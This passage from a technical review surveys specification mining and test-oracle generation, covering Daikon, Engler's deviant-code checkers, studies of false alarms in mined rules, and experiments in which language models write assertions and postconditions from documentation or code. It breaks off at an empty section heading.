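*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks for invariants, which are properties that hold every time a program reaches a certain point. A developer runs the program's tests on a copy with extra code that records the values of variables whenever a function starts or finishes. Daikon fills in templates, such as "x is never zero", "x is less than y" and "y = ax + b", with every suitable variable or combination of variables, including derived quantities such as the length or sum of a list. It checks each candidate against the recorded values and drops it at the first counterexample.

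One example is a small function that adds y to a stored number. In the sample calls, the stored number goes from 2 to 3, from 13 to 14, from 3 to 4 and so on. Two of these calls are enough to work out that a and b are both 1 in "new = a × old + b", and the other calls fit too. The calls therefore support the rule that the function adds 1. The code would add any number, but y happened to be 1 in every call.

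Some surviving candidates are coincidences. Suppose a variable can take any of *r* equally likely values, one of which is zero. The probability that *s* recorded values include no zero is (1 − 1/*r*)^*s*. With 200 possible values and 100 recorded values, this is about 61 percent, so the absence of zero would be weak evidence that the variable can't be zero. With 1,000 recorded values, it is about 0.7 percent. Daikon reports a rule only if the probability of the pattern arising by chance is below a limit the user chooses, which was 1 percent in the 2001 experiments.

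This calculation treats the recorded values as random draws, so it can't reveal that the person who wrote the tests left something out. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives an example using StackAr, a Java class that stores a stack, which is a list in which the last item added is the first removed. When they ran Daikon on StackAr's tests, it reported that no item on the stack is ever null, Java's marker for a missing object. StackAr doesn't require this, but it was true of every run because the tests never put null on the stack.

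Running the same tests a thousand more times would only make the rule look better supported, but a single test that puts null on the stack would eliminate it. If a tester turned the rule into an assertion, the first program to put null on the stack would set off a false alarm. Ernst and colleagues still consider the rule worth reporting because it shows a gap in the tests.

Mined rules can also expose a bug when they differ from what a programmer expects. In the 2001 paper, two programmers used Daikon's output while extending a 563-line C program with no comments or documentation. They expected one index always to be less than another, but Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal. They looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that some inputs overran a 100-element array, an error that had apparently gone unnoticed despite a suite of 5,542 tests. Daikon had fitted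 its rule to the faulty runs as well as the good ones, and the programmers investigated because they had expected a different rule.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many rules concern the order of a program's actions. A program that accepts network connections must create a socket (its end of the connection), give it an address, listen, accept each caller and finally close the socket. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) learn such rules from traces, records of the calls a program made and the values it passed.

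Their system first links each call that produces a value to the later calls that use it. If the program receives socket number 7, for example, the system links that call to every later call that mentions socket 7. Starting from a type of call the user has chosen, the system extracts small groups of linked calls. It replaces particular values with standard names, so that socket 7 in one run and socket 12 in another both become "x". A learning program then combines the groups into a state machine, a diagram in which each arrow represents a call and is weighted by how often it occurs. Finally, the system deletes rarely used arrows, and a person checks what remains.

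Deleting the rare arrows relies on the assumption that common behavior is correct. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Ammons and colleagues cite a proof by E. Mark Gold that no learner can be guaranteed to identify the right state machine from correct examples alone. Any finite set of examples fits both a rule that allows only those sequences and broader rules that allow more. Frequencies give the learner a reason to prefer one rule over another.

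The researchers tried the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix. Under a written convention, a program that takes control of the "selection", the text a user has marked for copying, must pass on the time of the event that prompted it. The miner did not find this rule when trained on all the programs, because there were few traces and several of them broke the rule. The researchers then started from one program's trace, had an expert check the resulting rule, and added 15 other programs one at a time.

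Four of the 15 programs satisfied the rule immediately. For six of the other 11, the mined rule was too narrow, and the expert accepted the program's behavior. Three more used the selection for a purpose of their own that the convention did not cover. The last two had real bugs. So about one alarm in five was a bug, and the expert had a written convention to consult when deciding which ones were.

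### Code that departs from the pattern

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, looked for patterns in source code without running it. They treated each line as evidence of what its programmer believed. One Linux driver checked whether the pointer `card` was null and, if it was, tried to read data through `card` to print an error message. The check implies that `card` is null there, and the read implies that it isn't, so the code must contain an error. A tool can find such contradictions without knowing what the code is for.

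This method can't always identify which line is wrong. One driver, for example, used a pointer before checking whether it was null. Either the check was unnecessary or the earlier use was dangerous, depending on whether the programmer expected that the pointer could be null there.

Other patterns may be coincidences, so Engler and colleagues rank them statistically. In one of their examples, a program uses a shared variable *a* four times, three of them while holding a lock that keeps other parts of the program from interfering. It uses another variable, *b*, three times but holds the lock only once. The tool provisionally assumes that the lock protects both variables, counts how often the code follows each rule, and calculates

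z = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of uses, *e* is the number that follow the rule and *p*₀ is the share expected to follow it, typically 0.9. This gives −1 for *a* and about −3.3 for *b*, so the unprotected use of *a* is more likely to be a bug. If 999 of 1,000 uses followed a rule, z would be about 10.4, and the one exception would rank near the top of the list. A person reads down the list and stops when false alarms become too frequent.

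One of their checkers used this method to infer which functions can fail and therefore need their results checked. In the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, it found 195 bugs and raised 37 false alarms, a precision of 84 percent. Of the bugs, 116 involved functions that the researchers had not known could fail. The 84 percent covers only the reports they inspected, and they started with the most promising. They were not kernel developers and could have misjudged some cases, but they sent almost all of the bugs they found to the developers, who fixed many of them.

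### Tests that record current behavior

EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests for Java programs. They produce an assertion by running a test and recording some property of the result, as Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim (2025) explain in *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs*. The assertion has the form *f*(*x*) = *v*, where *v* is whatever *f*(*x*) returned when the tool generated the test.

This is an implementation-derived oracle, so it passes on the version it came from even if *v* is wrong, unless the program's results vary from run to run. For the faulty isLeapYear function, it would check that the result for 1900 is true, and it would fail once a developer fixed the century rule.

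EvoSuite also favors assertions that detect mutants, which are deliberately faulty copies of a program. This makes its tests more sensitive to changes but doesn't make the recorded answers more likely to be right. If the original function is faulty and a mutant happens to restore the century rule, EvoSuite favors an assertion that rejects the correct version.

These assertions are still useful for catching accidental changes. Molina and Gorla (2024), in *Test Oracle Automation in the era of LLMs*, point out that how one can find a rule's false alarms depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to protect the current version against later changes, a tool can search for an input on which the current version breaks it, and any such input shows that the rule is wrong. If the rule is meant to test the current version, such an input might instead reveal a bug, and a person may have to decide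 whether the rule or the program is wrong.

### How often the alarms are false

Mining generalizes from examples, so existing tools commonly infer "false" specifications, as Gabel and Su note in *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012). *How Good are the Specs* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) measured the consequences for rules about Java's standard library. A longer version, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues), describes the study's design in detail.

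The researchers used 17 rules that earlier work had mined from traces and 182 that people had written from the library's documentation. One handwritten rule says that if several threads may use a collection at once, a program must lock it before looping over its contents. The researchers ran the tests of 200 open-source projects with a tool that detected violations. Two reviewers independently classified most of the violations they inspected. For those that seemed to be real bugs, the team proposed fixes to the projects' developers unless the bugs had already disappeared.

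They inspected a random sample of 200 of the 1,141 violations of mined rules, and 97.89 percent were false alarms. Of the 652 violations of handwritten rules, 82.81 percent were false alarms. These percentages match 186 out of 190 and 530 out of 640, so they seem to exclude cases the reviewers could not settle. Only four of the sampled violations of mined rules were real bugs, and only 3 of the 17 mined rules led to any.

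Developers accepted 76 of the 95 fixes and rejected three, and the other 16 were still pending. So the reviewers were usually right when they thought they had found a bug. They did not send developers the violations they had dismissed, and some of those may also have been bugs, but the mined rules would be precise only if the reviewers had wrongly dismissed a great many.

Two earlier studies that used rules from the same mining project reported false alarm rates of 0 and 49 percent. Both tested the rules on a standard set of benchmark programs, and neither reported the bugs to developers. The new study covered far more projects, all of which passed their own tests before monitoring began. In such software, most unusual code is probably harmless, so even a rule that is usually right will produce mostly false alarms.

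The handwritten rules also did badly, so mining was not the only problem. They formalized sentences in the documentation that contained "must", "should" or "it is better to", and a program can ignore "it is better to" advice and still do what its developers want. A follow-up study tested only handwritten rules on 18 larger and more actively maintained projects, and 85.95 percent of the inspected violations were false alarms.

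These results differ sharply from the 84 percent precision that Engler and colleagues achieved, but the two studies measured different things. Engler's team inferred rules from the same system it was checking and read the best-supported alarms first. Legunsen's team applied rules from elsewhere to many projects and sampled the mined rules' alarms at random. Ranking may explain much of the difference. If so, a mined rule is more useful for choosing what to inspect first than for deciding whether a test passes.

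### Asking people to sort the rules

Most mining tools rely on a person to throw out the bad rules. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested how well people do this. They gave each of 30 students at two South Korean universities a printout of one of three Java classes, with 84 to 127 rules that Daikon had inferred from 1,000 random tests. The 11 graduate students had 60 minutes to mark the rules as correct or incorrect, and the 19 undergraduates had 35.

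To make the answer key, the researchers tried to break each rule with 100,000 new random tests and then with another day of random testing. Three of the researchers examined the surviving rules. The table gives the average share of rules that the students judged correctly.

| Java class | Graduates, correct rules | Graduates, incorrect rules | Undergraduates, correct rules | Undergraduates, incorrect rules |
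|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack (StackAr) | 90.9% | 55.5% | 74.5% | 41.4% |
| Matrix | 75.9% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 60.1% |
| Polynomial | 71.4% | 46.1% | 68.3% | 54.7% |

On average, students misjudged between 9.1 and 31.7 percent of the correct rules and between 26.1 and 58.6 percent of the incorrect ones. Their grades, experience and the complexity of the code did not explain how well they did.

With error rates like these, a review can achieve very little. Daikon produced 85 rules for StackAr, of which 55 were correct and 30 were incorrect. An undergraduate with average accuracy who answered every question would keep about 41 of the correct rules and 18 of the incorrect ones. The review would reduce the share of incorrect rules only from 35 percent to about 30 percent, and it would discard a quarter of the correct rules.

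Developers who know the code might do better than students reading an unfamiliar class on paper. An earlier study found that people could easily remove incorrect rules, but its participants had a tool that checked the rules against the code.

The students also had an easier task than judging whether a rule was intended. Staats and colleagues told them to assume the program was correct and judge only whether each rule was true of it. The researchers also removed all preconditions, the rules about what a function's callers must supply, because a precondition reflects intended behavior, "which a tester cannot possibly know". For example, a student could see from the code that a stack can contain null and reject the rule that it never does, but deciding whether the stack should accept null would require knowing what its author wanted.

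### What language models add

Daikon's templates compare variables' values and ignore their names. Names and comments often show what a programmer meant, and miners used some of this information long before language models. Engler and colleagues called such clues latent specifications. Their tools looked for words like "lock" and "release" in function names to find calls that belong together. The tools also recognized that code after a call to a function named panic never runs, because panic stops the machine. Using this convention eliminated hundreds of false alarms from their null-pointer checkers.

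Someone had to specify each convention for those tools. A language model has already learned many of them in training, along with examples of programs that do similar work, and it can also use the comments in the code. Molina and Gorla gave ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, the code that adds an item to a stack and asked for a postcondition, a condition that must hold whenever the function finishes. The model proposed that the item at the top of the stack must equal the one just added. The rule is sensible, and the model produced it without any test runs. However, the assertion it wrote crashes if the new item is null. Daikon made the same unsupported assumption about null for StackAr, but the model's assumption did not come from a test suite.

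Knowledge of similar programs would not be enough to determine whether a behavior was intended. In Java's standard library, for example, ArrayList accepts null and ArrayDeque rejects it. A model that knows both can recognize that null handling is worth asking about, but it can't infer from them whether another class was meant to accept null.

A model may have been trained on the program it is testing. Molina and Gorla removed the assertions from a test in Apache Commons Collections, a public Java library, and asked ChatGPT-3.5 to complete it. The model reproduced the original assertions, adding only explanatory messages, and used a function that the prompt had not mentioned. They present this as an example of training data leaking into an evaluation. Such recall could help someone testing a well-known library, because the original tests record what its developers expected. It doesn't help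 with a private program, and it makes a model look better on public benchmarks than it will be elsewhere.

Neither example measures whether a model makes mined rules more precise, and ChatGPT-3.5 is far behind current models. In their 2025 review, Molina and colleagues found 37 studies that used language models to produce test oracles, of which 29 dealt with assertions for individual tests and only three with invariants and similar general rules. The review reports that up to 20 percent of the oracles produced by older tools that learn from program runs are false positives. To show that models improve precision, a study would have to compare a model with those tools on the same programs and have developers judge which rules they intended.

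One way to combine the two approaches is to let a model propose rules and then use test runs to eliminate the bad ones. A test that puts null on the stack would expose the faulty postcondition. But this filter treats the current program as correct. If a model proposed the century rule for the faulty isLeapYear function, a run with 1900 would contradict it, and the filter would discard the rule that could have revealed the bug.

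## Turning documentation and requirements into checks

Rules mined from a program's behavior rarely contradict that behavior, but a check written from documentation can fail on its first run because it is based on what someone said the program should do. Older tools either required comments in a structured format or could write only a few kinds of check, such as whether a value may be null. Language models accept ordinary prose, so the open question is how often the resulting checks are right.

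### From a comment to an assertion

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a Python function, remove_duplicates. Its programmer wants it to drop every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. But the docstring doesn't make clear whether to drop all copies of a repeated number or keep one, which would give [1, 2, 3, 4].

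In the default setup, the model receives the docstring and the first line of the function, which names its inputs, but not the code. The prompt asks for a postcondition that holds for every input, not an example with one particular answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced two. One uses `len`, which gives the size of a collection:

```
assert len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))
```

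The other uses `count`, which gives the number of times a value occurs in a list:

```
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

To run either check, a test calls the function and then evaluates the line with `numbers` set to the input list and `return_list` set to the function's output.

The line with `len` requires the input and the answer to contain equally many different numbers. In the example, the input has four and the correct answer has three, so the check fails. It rejects correct code because GPT-4 took the docstring to mean "keep one copy". The line with `count` requires every number in the answer to occur exactly once in the input. It accepts [1, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], as the programmer would want.

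Yet the `count` line is also too weak. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, because there would be no numbers to examine. The check would also accept [3] or [4, 3, 1]. A tester could add that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the answer, and that the order must stay the same. The check would then describe everything the function does, and would amount to a second version of it. If the person or model writing that version had misread the docstring, the check would enforce the misreading on every input.

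### Two tests of a check

Endres and colleagues score a postcondition in two steps. They first run a reference solution, which they assume is correct, on a set of test inputs. The postcondition must be true for each input and the reference solution's output. This eliminates checks that are too strict, like the `len` line, but a check that is always true would pass.

The second step therefore measures how many mutants the check rejects:

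score = (mutants that violate the check on at least one test input) / (all mutants)

Traditional mutants differ from the original program by one or two small edits. Endres and colleagues wanted mistakes closer to those a programmer would make, so they had GPT-3.5 solve each problem 200 times and kept the wrong solutions. They then asked for 200 more solutions with deliberate errors, and discarded any mutant that failed exactly the same tests as another. The median problem had 55 mutants. A version of remove_duplicates that returns an empty list would be a mutant that passes the `count` line.

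They call the two measures correctness and completeness. The second name is confusing because Barr and colleagues define a complete oracle as one that raises no false alarms. Under their definitions, the reference solution tests for completeness and the mutants test for soundness.

The researchers tried this on 164 short Python problems and generated ten postconditions per problem with each prompt. In one prompt they asked only for a postcondition, and in another they asked for one that covered a single aspect of the function. The results below are for GPT-4 without the reference code.

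| Request | Checks that accepted the reference solution | Problems with at least one such check | Mutants rejected by an average correct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postcondition | 63% | 144 of 164 | 85% |
| A postcondition for one aspect | 77% | 158 of 164 | 52% |

Asking for a check of only a single aspect made the checks more likely to be correct, but they failed to reject almost half of the mutants. In a sample of 900 of these checks, 47 percent checked the type of the result, for example that it was a whole number, and these rejected 27 percent of mutants on average. Only 17.5 percent required part of the result to equal something calculated from the input, but those rejected 89 percent.

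The problems were favorable because they had descriptive docstrings and an average of 775 tests each. They came from a popular public benchmark, so GPT-4 could have been trained on them. Both scores also use the reference solution as a stand-in for the programmer's intention. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer who already had a solution known to be correct would need the check less.

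### Historical bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues ran a harder test on Defects4J, a public collection of past bugs in Java projects that includes the faulty and repaired versions of each program. They counted a bug as caught if a postcondition failed on the faulty version and passed all tests on the repaired one. GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, caught 64 of 525 bugs between them, or 12 percent.

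One of these bugs was in a function that wraps help text for command-line programs. The documentation described `width` as the number of characters to display per line, but the function indented every line after the first without leaving room for the indent. GPT-4, working from the documentation without seeing the code, wrote a check that no line may be longer than `width`, and this check exposed the bug.

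Most attempts were less useful. In GPT-4's best setup, 73 percent of the postconditions compiled and 39 percent passed on the repaired code, so nearly half of those that compiled were wrong. The researchers could discard these because they had the repaired code. A developer with only the faulty code would see some checks fail and would have to work out whether the program or the check was wrong each time.

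Documentation helped GPT-4 find a rule that Daikon, which infers rules from recorded values, missed. On 101 bugs that at least one of the other methods had caught, Daikon found only three rules that separated the faulty version from the repaired one, and two of those were wrong. For one statistical function, it reported that the result was always close to 1.0 or 1.5, which was true of the test runs. GPT-4 wrote that the result could not be negative, which holds for any input and exposed the bug.

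### TOGA and TOGLL

The other method in that comparison was TOGA, which Dinella and colleagues introduced in 2022. TOGA takes the function's code, any documentation, and a test prefix, which is the part of a test that sets up objects and runs the program before checking anything. It predicts whether the function should raise an error (an exception). If not, it fills in templates for possible assertions and uses a small neural network to choose one.

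TOGA was credited with finding 57 bugs from Defects4J, more than any earlier method. Only 5 of the 101 bugs in the comparison were caught by both TOGA and the language models' postconditions. TOGA was better at cases where a program should have raised an exception and didn't, because the postconditions did not cover exceptions. The postconditions caught many bugs that TOGA's generated test inputs never reached.

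Later work made TOGA's record look weaker. Hossain and Dwyer (2024), in *TOGLL*, reran it and counted 56 bugs, but 36 of these were found because a test prefix crashed on the faulty version, so a crash oracle would have found them without TOGA. They also cite a 2023 evaluation by Hossain and other colleagues, in which TOGA produced an assertion for only 38 percent of test prefixes. Of those assertions, 47 percent were false positives, as were 81 percent of its exception checks.

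Those percentages are shares of all the checks, not of the alarms. The evaluation used stable releases with no known bugs and counted every failed check as a false alarm, so the false discovery rate would be 100 percent for any tool that raised an alarm. From these figures, a developer could expect 1,000 TOGA assertions to raise about 470 false alarms on correct code.

Hossain and Dwyer's own tool, TOGLL, reduced the rates to 25 percent for assertions and 7 percent for exceptions. It uses a language model with only 110 million parameters, which they trained further on tests from EvoSuite. Excluding crashes, it caught 64 bugs in Defects4J, while TOGA caught 31. It also detected 13,318 mutants in 25 Java projects, including 1,023 that EvoSuite missed, though EvoSuite detected more overall (15,985).

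TOGLL's results are weaker evidence about intended behavior than these numbers suggest. TOGLL learned from EvoSuite's assertions, which record what the code does. The false positive test then measured agreement with existing code, so an assertion that exposed an undiscovered bug in one of the releases would have counted as an error. The Defects4J results don't have this problem, but TOGLL's underlying model had been trained on public code, which may have included those projects and their bug fixes.

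The choice of key also affects how useful documentation appears to be. When Hossain and Dwyer gave seven models only a test prefix, the models reproduced EvoSuite's assertion 55 percent of the time on average. Adding the documentation raised this to 64 percent, while adding the function's code raised it to 77 percent. Supplying both gave no further gain. The key recorded what the code did, so the code was naturally the best guide to it. At TU Delft, *Evaluating the Impact of Software Context* similarly found that documentation helped when a model saw little code, but had a limited or even negative effect when it saw more. Part of the reason may be that models themselves are prone to writing checks that match a program's actual behavior, as Konstantinou and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?*

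### Tests written after the models' training

Defects4J dates from 2014, so both its bugs and their fixes could be in the training data of most recent models. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025) avoided this by collecting 13,866 assertions that developers of 135 Java projects had written after September 1, 2024, when the models they used had finished training. They removed each assertion from its test and had open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families generate the missing one.

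The best models produced an assertion that contained the developer's text, or was contained in it, about 30 percent of the time. This understates their ability, because two assertions can check the same thing in different words. The study therefore also measured how many mutants the generated assertions detected. In its best-known result, the model's assertions detected 43 percent of mutants and the developers' assertions detected 45 percent.

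That result comes from one model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on four projects. The table shows the share of mutants detected with no assertions, with the model's assertions, and with the developers' assertions.

| Project | No assertions | Model's assertions | Developers' assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% |

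The model did better than the developers on nfe and worse on the other three projects. The near tie depends on nfe, because without it the model averages about 31 percent and the developers about 40 percent.

The scores also leave out the model's failures. The model wrote 79 assertions for these projects, of which 32 did not compile and 8 failed when run. The researchers discarded all 40 because the mutation tool works only with tests that pass on the original program. They inspected the 8 that failed and found that each was wrong, so 17 percent of the 47 assertions that ran were false alarms. Discarding failed assertions did no harm in this sample, but on a program with a bug it would also remove any assertion that exposed the bug, as Molinelli and colleagues acknowledge.

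The new tests were not in the models' training data, but the projects were older, so the models may have seen much of the code and many earlier tests. About two-thirds of the new tests also contained more than one assertion, and the prompt included any that came before the gap, so a model could often continue the developer's pattern without working out what the program was for.

In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) tested two models, StarCoder and gpt-4o-mini, on 36 bugs from a collection of recent Java bugs intended to postdate the models' training. For each bug, they took a test that exposed it, deleted the assertions and asked a model to write new ones. The models saw the test and, in some setups, the faulty code, but they were not told there was a bug. The new assertions had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired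 one.

One bug was in jsoup, a library for processing web pages. According to a comment, a function made a "deep copy" of a list of permitted page elements, meaning later changes to the original should not affect the copy. But the code copied only references to some of the data, so changing the original could also change the copy. The developers' test added an attribute to the original and checked that the copy still didn't allow it. A model could work out the same expected result from the comment, even though the code contradicted it.

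The best of 18 setups succeeded 74.4 percent of the time. It gave gpt-4o-mini the whole faulty class and three example assertions from the same project. With only 36 bugs, chance could move this figure by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and picking the best of 18 results inflates it somewhat. Across all its setups, gpt-4o-mini averaged 40 percent, mostly because only half of its assertions compiled.

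StarCoder had a different weakness. When it was given the whole class and no examples, 93 percent of its output compiled and 88 percent failed on the faulty version, as it should, but only 60 percent passed on the repaired version. StarCoder often wrote more assertions than the test needed, and one wrong assertion is enough to make a correct program fail.

Bodicoat and colleagues tested only functions with bugs, and they point out that most code is correct. Their results therefore can't show how many false alarms a team would get using these models on a whole project. An assertion that always failed would catch every bug in the sample, and only running it on the repaired version would show that it was worthless.

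### Requirements without code

In all of these experiments except some of the postcondition tests, the model could see at least part of the program or its existing tests. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, withheld the code. They studied ten Defects4J bugs from Lang, a library of basic Java functions. For each, they read the repair and wrote a nontechnical requirement describing the behavior it restored. Five models received this text and the function's name, inputs and output type, and wrote Java code to calculate the expected result.

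Ma and Eisty also wrote their own code to produce the results expected under the requirements. They compared each model's answers with the results of this code and, separately, with those of the program in Defects4J. DeepSeek-V3 did best, agreeing with the researchers' code on 88.9 percent of tests and with the program on 85.9 percent. Mistral-7B did worst, at 66.2 and 64.4 percent. Four of the five models agreed more often with the researchers' code than with the program, while Gemma-3n agreed slightly more often with the program.

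That pattern is encouraging but not surprising, since the models had seen the requirement and not the program. The difference was at most about three percentage points, on ten bugs. The same two people wrote the requirements, the reference answers and the tests after reading the repairs. A customer writing a requirement before the software exists would not know which detail the programmer would get wrong, and might leave it out.

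Difficulty varied greatly between bugs. Every model handled a rule about time zones perfectly, but none did well at choosing a type of number by counting digits. Ma and Eisty found no clear relationship between accuracy and how ambiguous a requirement was. But they had only ten requirements, and a single language model rated their ambiguity, so they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

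Training exposure is a concern here too, because a model trained on Lang's public code could use it to fill in details missing from a requirement. Even at 89 percent accuracy, about one expected answer in nine is wrong, and each wrong answer would raise a false alarm on a correct program.

None of these studies used a model released in 2026, and newer systems are better at writing specifications, at least for small problems. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, describes an evaluation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a program verification benchmark called CLEVER. Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems, while the benchmark's own scoring accepted 81.3 percent. Some of the difference may come from descriptions that can reasonably be read in more than one way, as with remove_duplicates. A better model can specify either reading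 correctly without being able to determine which one the programmer intended.

### What a proof leaves open

Tests check a program on particular inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a stated property on every input the property covers. Another program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof. Language models suit this work because, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*, the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up along the way.

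The checker can't determine whether anyone wanted the property. A model could flawlessly prove that remove_duplicates always satisfies the `count` line even if the function always returned an empty list. A property that is too strict can do more damage. If a developer told an agent to edit the function until it satisfied the `len` line, the agent could break a correct function by making it keep one copy of every number, and the proof would then succeed.

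In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such work had historically taken experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). If the proof checker works, people can trust the result without reading every line, but they do need to read the property being proved and the assumptions about the computer that runs the program.

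Anthropic and Theorem took the properties they proved from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes and security flaws in open-source software, rather than trying to work out what each library was for. Each test is a small program that passes generated data to a library and checks for failures. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs show that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor.

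This extends a crash oracle from the inputs someone happened to try to every input below the limit. That greatly improves security, and Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs along the way that had gone undetected for years. Checking this property also avoids most of the difficulty of judging intention, because hardly anyone wants a library to corrupt memory. But because the property applies to almost any library, it leaves most of what each library is meant to do unchecked. For example, a calendar library could treat 1900 as a leap year and still exit normally every time.

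The proofs establish more where a developer has put an assertion in the code, because they show that the assertion never fails. How much more depends on the assertion. If it requires a date function to return a number from 1 to 31, the proof rules out day 45 but not a wrong day within that range.

Testers can use mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a program, to find properties that are too weak before anyone relies on a proof. For instance, a tester can make a file reader return an empty result for every file and check whether the property still holds. If it does, the property is too weak to show that the program reads files correctly. A property that is strong but wrong is harder to find, because it may reject every mutant as well as the program its developers wanted. Only someone who knows what the program is supposed to do can recognize that the property needs to change,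 not the code.

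## When a model takes the code as proof of what was intended

When nobody has written down what a program should do, the most detailed description available is usually its own code, so many tools show a language model the code when they ask it to write a check. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that, of 20 approaches that ask a model for checks, 75 percent put the program under test in the prompt. Seeing the code helps the model write a test that compiles and calls the right functions. But if the code is faulty, the model may take the faulty behavior as intended and write a check that passes with the bug and fails once it is fixed.

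### Crossing the code with the assertion

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024; first published as *Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?*) tested whether models make this mistake. The researchers gave a model some code and a test, and asked it to say in one word whether the test's assertion was correct. They covered all four combinations of correct or faulty code with a correct or faulty assertion.

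The code came from 24 open-source Java repositories. The researchers assumed that it was correct and took their correct assertions from EvoSuite, which had recorded them from that code. "Intended" in this experiment therefore means whatever the original program did. The researchers made faulty versions with µBERT, a tool that uses a small language model to rewrite pieces of a program. Their wrong assertions were ones that a language model had written and that failed on the original code.

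The study tested four models, all released by the end of 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, and Mistral's programming model Codestral. The table shows how often each gave the right verdict with the fullest prompt, which included the whole class and the function's documentation.

| Model | Accepted correct assertions, correct code | Accepted correct assertions, faulty code | Rejected wrong assertions, correct code | Rejected wrong assertions, faulty code |
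|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.17% | 39.02% | 81.05% | 96.10% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.31% | 37.18% | 62.47% | 84.32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.33% | 46.58% | 66.30% | 77.52% |
| Codestral | 80.55% | 72.02% | 48.42% | 76.95% |

All four models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the models judge assertions by what the code does, not what it should do. That would explain the drop, but not why all four also rejected more of the wrong assertions. Both changes would occur if the models were more likely to answer "incorrect" when shown faulty code.

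Averaging a model's two rates for each kind of code cancels out much of this readiness. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 68.1 percent with correct code and 67.6 percent with faulty code, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 63.3 and 62.1 percent. With faulty code, GPT-3.5-turbo's average rose from 53.4 to 60.8 percent and Codestral's from 64.5 to 74.5 percent. Faulty code therefore did little or no harm to the models' ability to tell correct assertions from wrong ones, and at least part of the drop in accepted assertions probably reflects a greater readiness to reject.

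The researchers noticed some of this themselves, writing that the three general-purpose models tend to reject assertions. When they asked a model why it had rejected certain correct ones, its answer was often that the assertion was right but too vague to be useful. In one case, the model predicted that the assertion would pass and still labeled it incorrect. A one-word verdict doesn't distinguish wrong assertions from correct but uninformative ones, and EvoSuite generates many uninformative assertions.

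*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that judged code against written requirements. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs on two benchmarks. However, as prompts grew more complex, it rejected correct programs more often.

### The assertion that would settle it

The averages don't rule out that the models also trusted the code, because of the kind of wrong assertion the experiment used. Suppose a model sees the faulty isLeapYear function, which lacks the century rule, and must judge three assertions.

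| Assertion | Judge that knows the intention | Judge that trusts the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 is not a leap year | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2023 is a leap year | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1900 is a leap year | Rejects | Accepts |

The claim that 1900 is a leap year is the decisive case because it is wrong but agrees with the faulty code. A judge that trusts the code would accept the claim, while one that is generally inclined to reject claims would reject it.

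Konstantinou and colleagues counted an assertion as wrong if it failed on the original code, whether or not it passed on the faulty version. The models generated these assertions from correct code, so an assertion could match a fault that µBERT introduced separately only by chance. Most were probably like the claim about 2023, which is wrong under either version of the code. Some may have matched the fault, especially in functions that return only true or false, but the results don't separate them. DeepSeek-V3's 96.10 percent could therefore result from judging by the intention, judging by the code or rejecting nearly every assertion.

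The clearest sign that a model treated the code as correct is one model's explanation for rejecting a correct assertion. The explanation was that the function "is expected to return -2", a value taken from the faulty code. This is a single example, and a model's explanation doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a verdict.

The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons before it answers. With the fullest prompt, the model accepted 92.45 percent of correct assertions when the code was correct and 65.39 percent when the code was faulty. That 27-point drop is larger than the drop for any of the older models, and GPT-5-mini plainly wasn't rejecting everything. Perhaps it was better at working out what the faulty code would return, and so noticed the conflict with the assertion more often. But the repeat included only correct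 assertions, so it can't show how much of the drop came from trust in the code.

### What names contribute

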